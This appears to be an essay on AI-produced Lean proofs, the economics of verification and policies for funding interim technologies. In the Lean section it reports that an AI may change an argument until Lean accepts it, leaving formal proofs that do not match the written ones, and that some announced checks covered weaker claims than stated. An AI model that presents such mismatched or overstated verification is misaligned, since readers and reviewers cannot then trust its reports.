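General models learned to translate mathematics into Lean reliably in the summer of 2026. The machine translations of 26 textbooks that Meta presented in May were still full of errors. In early September, Anthropic's agents produced a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proof took eleven days and 13 million lines of code, and that by November Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours.

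This made it possible to settle old doubts. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. It had problems, which he believed he had fixed, and it grew to more than 500 pages. A machine-checked version appeared in November 2026. Axiom also formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result that takes up tens of thousands of pages and that no single person had fully understood. In the process it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

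Mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers by following the instructions in *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). In 2024, people had to translate even the questions into Lean for AlphaProof.

OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October 2026 shows that formal checking had only partly returned. Xena found some Lean code with about 45% of the papers, while Quanta Magazine counts formal proofs for only about a third of the results. Part of the difference may come from code that does not prove the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so readers had to judge those arguments themselves.

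The shift towards general AI first reduced the share of impressive results that came with a proof in Lean. That share later rose, mainly because general models became good at machine checking. The effect on verifiable AI would therefore have looked negative in August 2025 and positive in November 2026.

### What Lean leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they meant. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. If a programmer writes "natural numbers" in Lean, the statement also covers zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean will never accept a proof of it.

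Someone would soon notice that mistake, but might not notice one that makes a theorem easier to prove. If the programmer had accidentally covered only cases where c is smaller than a, the statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof, and a careless reader might think it had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

The statement of Fermat's theorem is short enough for a person to check in a line or two, but statements in modern mathematics often need long definitions. In November 2026, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Lean's main library. Axiom's statement about finite simple groups depended on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system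 proved the theorem, which would have been unlikely if a definition were badly wrong.

Lean's Comparator tool compares a finished proof with a separate file containing the theorem and checks that the proof uses only permitted assumptions. People then have less to read and can concentrate on the theorem and its definitions, however long the proof is.

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory shows that this remaining work can be difficult. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI proved that a version of it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five experts spent several weeks examining the result. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain that a computer had verified the proof, so the hard question was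 whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced.

The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, an omission that no proof checker could have detected.

In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is essentially the standard sphere. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted the proof of one. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the accompanying papers also claim there are infinitely many counterexamples. A reader who hears only that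 "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily think the check covers this larger claim too.

A prose explanation can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can become infinite in a finite time. It found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An AI that has to produce a proof Lean accepts may change the argument until it works. Lean's check then confirms the theorem, but not that the original argument was right.

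Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their result is about all possible texts, so a careful translator can still translate a particular paper correctly. But a successful Lean check does not prove that the translation was faithful.

The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is correct, although they describe the written proof as mostly incomprehensible. The result reversed the situation of 2025, when mathematicians could read the gold-medal answers but a computer could not check them.

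Avigad and colleagues, all experienced Lean users, worry that companies will spend millions of dollars on checked proofs that nobody uses. A team working on a theorem about packing spheres received AI-written Lean code for it, tried to tidy the code, and found it easier to start again, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues want proofs that other people can learn from, adapt and build on, which takes more than getting Lean to accept them.

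### Does cheap output make checking scarce?

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu predicted something like this in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026). The paper compares the cost of getting a machine to do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing power keeps lowering the first cost, but the second can fall only so far because verification takes human time. As the gap grows, the amount of useful work depends less on how much machines produce and more on how much people can check.

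Suppose a program costs £5,000 to write and £1,000 to check, so checking is a sixth of the total. If AI then writes the program for £10, checking is 99% of the total, and a company that wants more reliable software has to find more people who can check it. It may also be tempted to skip the check. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to do so, because they would keep the savings while others suffered much of the harm.

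The Yang–Mills review fits the prediction well. If each of OpenAI's 722 papers took such a committee three weeks, a single committee would need more than forty years to review them all. Most of the papers are surely easier to judge, and many experts can work at once, but even a tenth of that time would be a large burden on people who also have their own research to do.

Software is a better test, because companies have to decide how much checking to buy, and there are signs that demand is growing. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* describes a company founded in early 2026. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports a $2.2m investment in a London company whose AI searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. By June 2026, Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, had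 more than 250,000 installations, and its industrial users included Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft (Lean, 2026).

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The investments show what investors expect customers to want, and an installation may belong to a student who used Lean once. To confirm the prediction, we would want to know whether companies spend a growing share of their software budgets on verification, and whether pay is rising faster for programmers who can do it than for others.

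The prediction also needs refining for software verification, because AI has made some of the checking cheap. seL4, the core of an operating system, took roughly two person-years to design and write, and about eleven more to prove correct. Ammann reports that components like seL4 held up when professional attackers tried to break into real systems that used them, including a helicopter that carried people. But few companies could afford to put five times as much work into the proof as into the program.

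General models have started to remove this obstacle. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that an expert at a verification company was surprised when Claude Code, a general programming agent, completed many difficult proof steps by itself, though he still had to act as its project manager. By 2026 Anthropic was using Claude to prove security properties of more than a hundred software libraries, as described in the first section.

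Writing a proof is becoming easier, like every other task that AI can do and a computer can score. Deciding what to prove is now the harder part. A proof that a bank's software never transfers more than the customer has authorised won't protect a customer whom a fraudster has tricked into authorising the transfer. Somebody has to think of that and change the specification. Ammann similarly expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs.

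Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to verify AI, because two models may share the same blind spots. Lean's hand-written kernel avoids part of this problem. But if one model writes the program, the specification and the explanation of both, all three can contain the same misunderstanding, and the kernel will still accept the proof.

### Where narrow models still lead

Outside mathematics, general models have overtaken narrow ones fastest where the work is mainly reading and writing. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model trained on decades of financial documents as well as general text. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared published results and found that GPT-4 had correctly answered 76% of a set of questions about company reports, against 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better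 at picking out the names of people and companies. A finance company that had waited for a better general model would have lost very little.

The same thing happened with medical examinations. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American licensing exam. That November, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 by improving only how they asked the questions. Microsoft's newer diagnostic system, described in the previous section, also relies on instructions to a general model.

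Medical images are different. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, doctors using a specialised program to read breast scans found 29% more cancers, with 44% less reading, than doctors working in the usual way. The trial did not include a general model, so it cannot show that the specialised program is more accurate than one. But a hospital choosing a system today can see how the specialised program performed on many real patients, while a company offering a general model would need years to produce similar evidence.

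In protein structure prediction, narrow systems compete mostly with each other. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 was much better than earlier methods at predicting how proteins bind to other molecules. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its newest system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test involving unfamiliar proteins. General models can help a biologist choose a protein, run one of these programs and interpret the result, which makes the programs more useful to people who are not experts in them.

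Weather forecasting has also moved from one specialised method to another. DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, beat the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional system, put its own AI model into daily use in February 2025 and found it up to 20% better on some measures. When a chatbot looks up and explains tomorrow's forecast, the numbers come from specialised systems like these.

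Weather models are also easy to check, since anyone can compare a forecast with the weather a few days later. The European centre still runs its older physics-based system alongside the new one. The AI models were trained on decades of past weather that the centre had reconstructed with its physics models, and they still depend on conventional methods to estimate the atmosphere's starting state for each forecast.

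## What could keep intermediate technologies funded?

The European weather centre still needs its physics-based system, but most older technologies depend on someone choosing to pay for them while a replacement is on the way. Buyers, legislators and donors have done this in several ways that address different causes of early defunding.

### Paying for a second source

A second source is another supplier that a buyer keeps in business in case the first one fails. When an older product is losing orders, as the Delta rocket did, this support can keep its factory open until it is clear whether the replacement works.

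The F-35 fighter shows what the insurance can cost. Pratt & Whitney made its engine, and Congress also paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop another for the same aircraft. In 2007 GAO estimated that buying and maintaining Pratt & Whitney's engines alone would cost about $53bn over the life of the fleet. Keeping the second engine would add $3.6bn to $4.5bn, or about 7–8%. GAO thought competition might save enough to cover this.

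If a second supplier adds 7.5% to spending each year, and losing the only supplier would cost half a year's spending, the second is worth having if the first would fail more than about once every seven years. This ignores any savings from competition.

The Pentagon thought the alternative engine for the F-35 was a waste of money and ended the project in 2011, after the government had spent about $3bn. Three years later an engine fire grounded the whole fleet, but only for about two weeks, so the Pentagon may have been right.

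NASA paid a much larger premium for a second source and got more for it. In 2014 it hired Boeing for $4.2bn and SpaceX for $2.6bn to build capsules that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The cheaper contract was 38% of the total, because a second source costs much more when the buyer has to pay for a whole new design. Boeing had far more experience, but SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020 and Boeing not until 2024, when its capsule had so many problems that NASA brought the two astronauts home with SpaceX.

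Splitting orders also makes each supplier's product more expensive, and two suppliers of the same technology may have the same fault.

### Budgets that the breakthrough's sponsor cannot raid

Milton Shaw could take money from light-water safety research for the breeder because he controlled both budgets. Congress ended this arrangement when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. From January 1975, one new agency developed reactors and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulated them. The law gave the regulator its own research office, which paid for the LOFT tests that Shaw's division had delayed.

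The split was not the only change that helped safety research, which had already received more money after Dixy Lee Ray removed it from Shaw's control. But a later chair could have reversed Ray's decision, whereas reversing the split would have taken an act of Congress. The protection was also narrow, because Congress expected the regulator to confirm that reactors were safe and left the development of safer ones to the other agency. A separate budget did not prevent general cuts either, and the regulator's research funding fell sharply in the 1980s.

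Having several independent funders also protects a project, since only one of them has to see its value, as Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development*. A single large funder can get some of the same benefit by spreading its money across many projects. The economist David Popp told Canada's parliament about a study of American government energy research in the 1970s and 1980s (openparliament.ca). Probably more than two-thirds of the projects failed, but the few successes were valuable enough to make the programme worthwhile.

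Funding for AI safety is less independent than the number of funders suggests. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists $400m in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and $60m from Longview Philanthropy. A project that Coefficient Giving rejected would have had far less money to apply for elsewhere. The bulletin also forecast $250m in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

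The AI Safety Fund is even closer to the companies building general AI. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the fund alongside several philanthropists. An outside institute managed it at first, but the Forum, which the same four companies had founded, took over after the institute announced in 2025 that it was closing. The fund may still choose good projects, but it has little protection if those companies change their minds about supporting it.

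### Promising to buy

A developer may give up on a product because customers are waiting for something better, or because the people who need it cannot afford it, as with malaria control. A government or charity can help by promising to buy the product once it exists.

The best-known example is a $1.5bn commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation offered it to companies that would supply poor countries. Each company agreed to sell its vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years, and in return received about $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of its supply. In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines and that this had saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

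All three economists helped design the scheme, and the estimate does not show how many of those children would have received a vaccine without the scheme. GSK and Pfizer were already developing their vaccines for rich countries, so critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors had overpaid. The economists' best evidence is that poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years sooner on pneumococcal vaccination than on rotavirus vaccination, which had no such commitment.

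A fairly short government guarantee can make a project worth funding. The three-year, £30m project from the earlier examples was worth £19m at an arrival rate of 20% a year. If a government guarantees £10m a year for the first three years after the product is ready, even if the breakthrough has arrived, the project is worth £33m and the owner goes ahead. The guarantee costs the government £14m on average in today's money, but nothing if the breakthrough takes more than six years, because other customers will have bought the product.

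Some products should be available but rarely used. Doctors try to use new antibiotics sparingly so that bacteria do not become resistant, which leaves the manufacturer with few sales. Since 2022 the English health service has therefore paid a fixed fee of up to £10m a year for each of two antibiotics, however much it uses. A funder could pay for a backup AI system in the same way.

Prizes are less suitable for a developer that is short of money, because it gets nothing until it wins. Britain's £8m Longitude Prize, for a rapid test to help doctors prescribe antibiotics, took ten years to find a winner. Prizes and purchase commitments also require the buyer to describe the product in advance, which is easier for a vaccine than for a technology whose best use nobody knows yet.

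### Tests instead of dates

With a "tripwire", a funder keeps paying for an alternative until the breakthrough passes a stated test. The alternative then keeps its funding if the forecast for the breakthrough was too optimistic. The American government instead set a time limit on its promise to keep making expendable rockets.

Legislators can repeal a tripwire, and sometimes they should. Congress set one for television in 1997, when it told stations to stop analogue broadcasts by the end of 2006 but allowed them to continue in any area where 15% or more of households could not receive digital television. Many areas were going to fail the test, and the government wanted the analogue frequencies for other uses, so in 2006 Congress replaced the test with a fixed date in 2009. Companies paid about $19bn for the frequencies at auction, so keeping the old technology for much longer would have been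 expensive.

A health service that spends £10m a year on a specialised program for reading breast scans could adopt this rule:

1. The service will fund the program until a general model has read 100,000 scans that were not in its training data. The model must find at most 15 fewer cancers than the program and raise no more false alarms.
2. The model must then work in ten hospitals for a year, at no greater cost per scan, while the program reads the same scans as a check.
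3. An organisation that funds neither system will choose the scans and publish the results.
4. When a model passes, the service will pay £1m a year for two more years to keep the program ready to restart.
5. If no model passes within five years, the service will review whether the program is still worth its cost.

The margin of 15 allows for chance. About 600 of the 100,000 women would have cancer. If the two systems disagreed about 60 of those cases, a general model as good as the program would find fewer cancers than the program nearly half the time, but it would miss the program's total by more than 15 only about 3% of the time.

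The review limits the cost. The service will have spent £50m on the program if a general model takes five years to pass the test, and £200m if it takes twenty. The rule also cannot stop the program's staff from leaving for better-paid work on general models. And a test written today may leave out something that matters later, such as whether the company selling the general model can withdraw it.

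### Developing safer technologies first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different reason to fund some technologies ahead of others. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that people should speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it, an approach now usually called "differential technology development". This approach responds to the problem that investors have little reason to pay for safety when most of the benefit goes to other people.

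Sandberg connects the idea to Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually develop every important capability that is possible, as long as research continues. If that is right, banning a dangerous technology only delays it, but people can still choose what to have ready when it arrives. Quantum computers, for example, may one day break most of today's encryption, so cryptographers are already replacing it with methods that should resist them.

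In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) distinguish technologies that make a risky technology safer, those that defend people against it, and those that provide its benefits with less risk. Differential technology development works only if people can predict a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

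Predictions about how a technology will be used can fail badly. Sandberg describes how Soviet censors in the 1960s let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber. Other cases are easier, and few people would struggle to see that solar power is safer to develop than a new long-lived poison. Sandberg thinks such judgements are least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which is a serious problem for AI. Better proof checkers, for instance, help people verify AI's work, but companies also use them to train more capable general models.

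Some governments now fund research into making AI more controllable. A joint Canadian and British project on keeping advanced AI under human oversight offers researchers grants of up to $1.8m, computing time and private investment (Government of Canada, 2025). In the United States, the National Science Foundation has started a programme with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to make AI more predictable and easier for its operators to understand. But the programme's stated purpose is breakthroughs for national security, so it may advance risky uses of AI as well as safety.

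### LawZero's money and results

LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30m, enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). By July 2026 it had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year (Patriquin, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, 2026).

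In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300m (LawZero, 2026), about seven times its starting budget. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computers in Canada. The full C$300m is about a thousandth of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of the year.

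LawZero was set up as a non-profit partly to protect it from commercial and political pressure, but it now depends heavily on two governments. Canada's minister for AI said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", which is a different goal from safety. LawZero has also accepted computing resources from Nvidia, whose chips most companies use to build general AI.

So far the laboratory has produced mainly theory. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a version of Scientist AI's prediction system that causes serious harm on purpose. One assumption is that such versions are very rare among those that training could produce. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or misuse of the system. The design also needs a program that separates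 facts in the training data from claims somebody made. The paper sets out what this program must do but does not supply it.

LawZero's *Research* also lists experiments in which existing language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal calculations. Patriquin reports that LawZero has not decided what it will sell, and that it first aims to build a tool that blocks harmful behaviour by other companies' models. The grant therefore supports a promising design rather than keeping a working alternative in use.

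### When protection lasts too long

The main objection to all these remedies is that they can keep money in a technology that no longer deserves it. The people who work on a protected programme know its strengths best, but they have the most to lose if it closes. Congress kept paying for a second engine for the F-35 for about five years after the Pentagon first tried to cancel it, with strong support from members from districts where it would be built.

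American ethanol is a more expensive example. Issues in Science and Technology's *Unlocking Clean Energy* reports that corn ethanol producers received $20bn in federal tax credits between 2004 and 2010. Congress also required fuel companies to use more biofuel every year, hoping to help a better kind made from waste and inedible parts of plants. But in 2015 Americans used 13.7 billion gallons of the older biofuels and only 2.2 million gallons of the new kind. Many older cars could not safely use petrol with more than 10% ethanol, and corn ethanol had already nearly reached that limit. The policy had also created a powerful lobby to defend it.

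The same article raised the concern that subsidies were protecting silicon solar panels from competition with better materials. The price of silicon panels has since fallen, from just under 50 cents a watt in 2015 to about 10 cents in 2024, but it is still hard to know whether another material would have done better with the same support.

Protecting a project's funding is especially risky in AI because general models can overtake a specialised tool within a year or two. At an arrival rate of 50% a year, the three-year, £30m project has an expected value of only £3m if none of its work remains useful after the breakthrough. A funder that protected ten such projects would expect to lose £270m and would keep skilled people from more useful work. If ARIA had guaranteed its £18m award for specialised AI in advance, it could not have moved the money to verification tools when general models improved.

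The pneumococcal vaccine commitment offered a fixed sum, so its cost could not grow even if the vaccines worked less well than hoped. A protected research budget has no such limit unless its funder sets one. The ethanol rules, by contrast, required fuel companies to buy more ethanol each year whether or not the better fuel became available.
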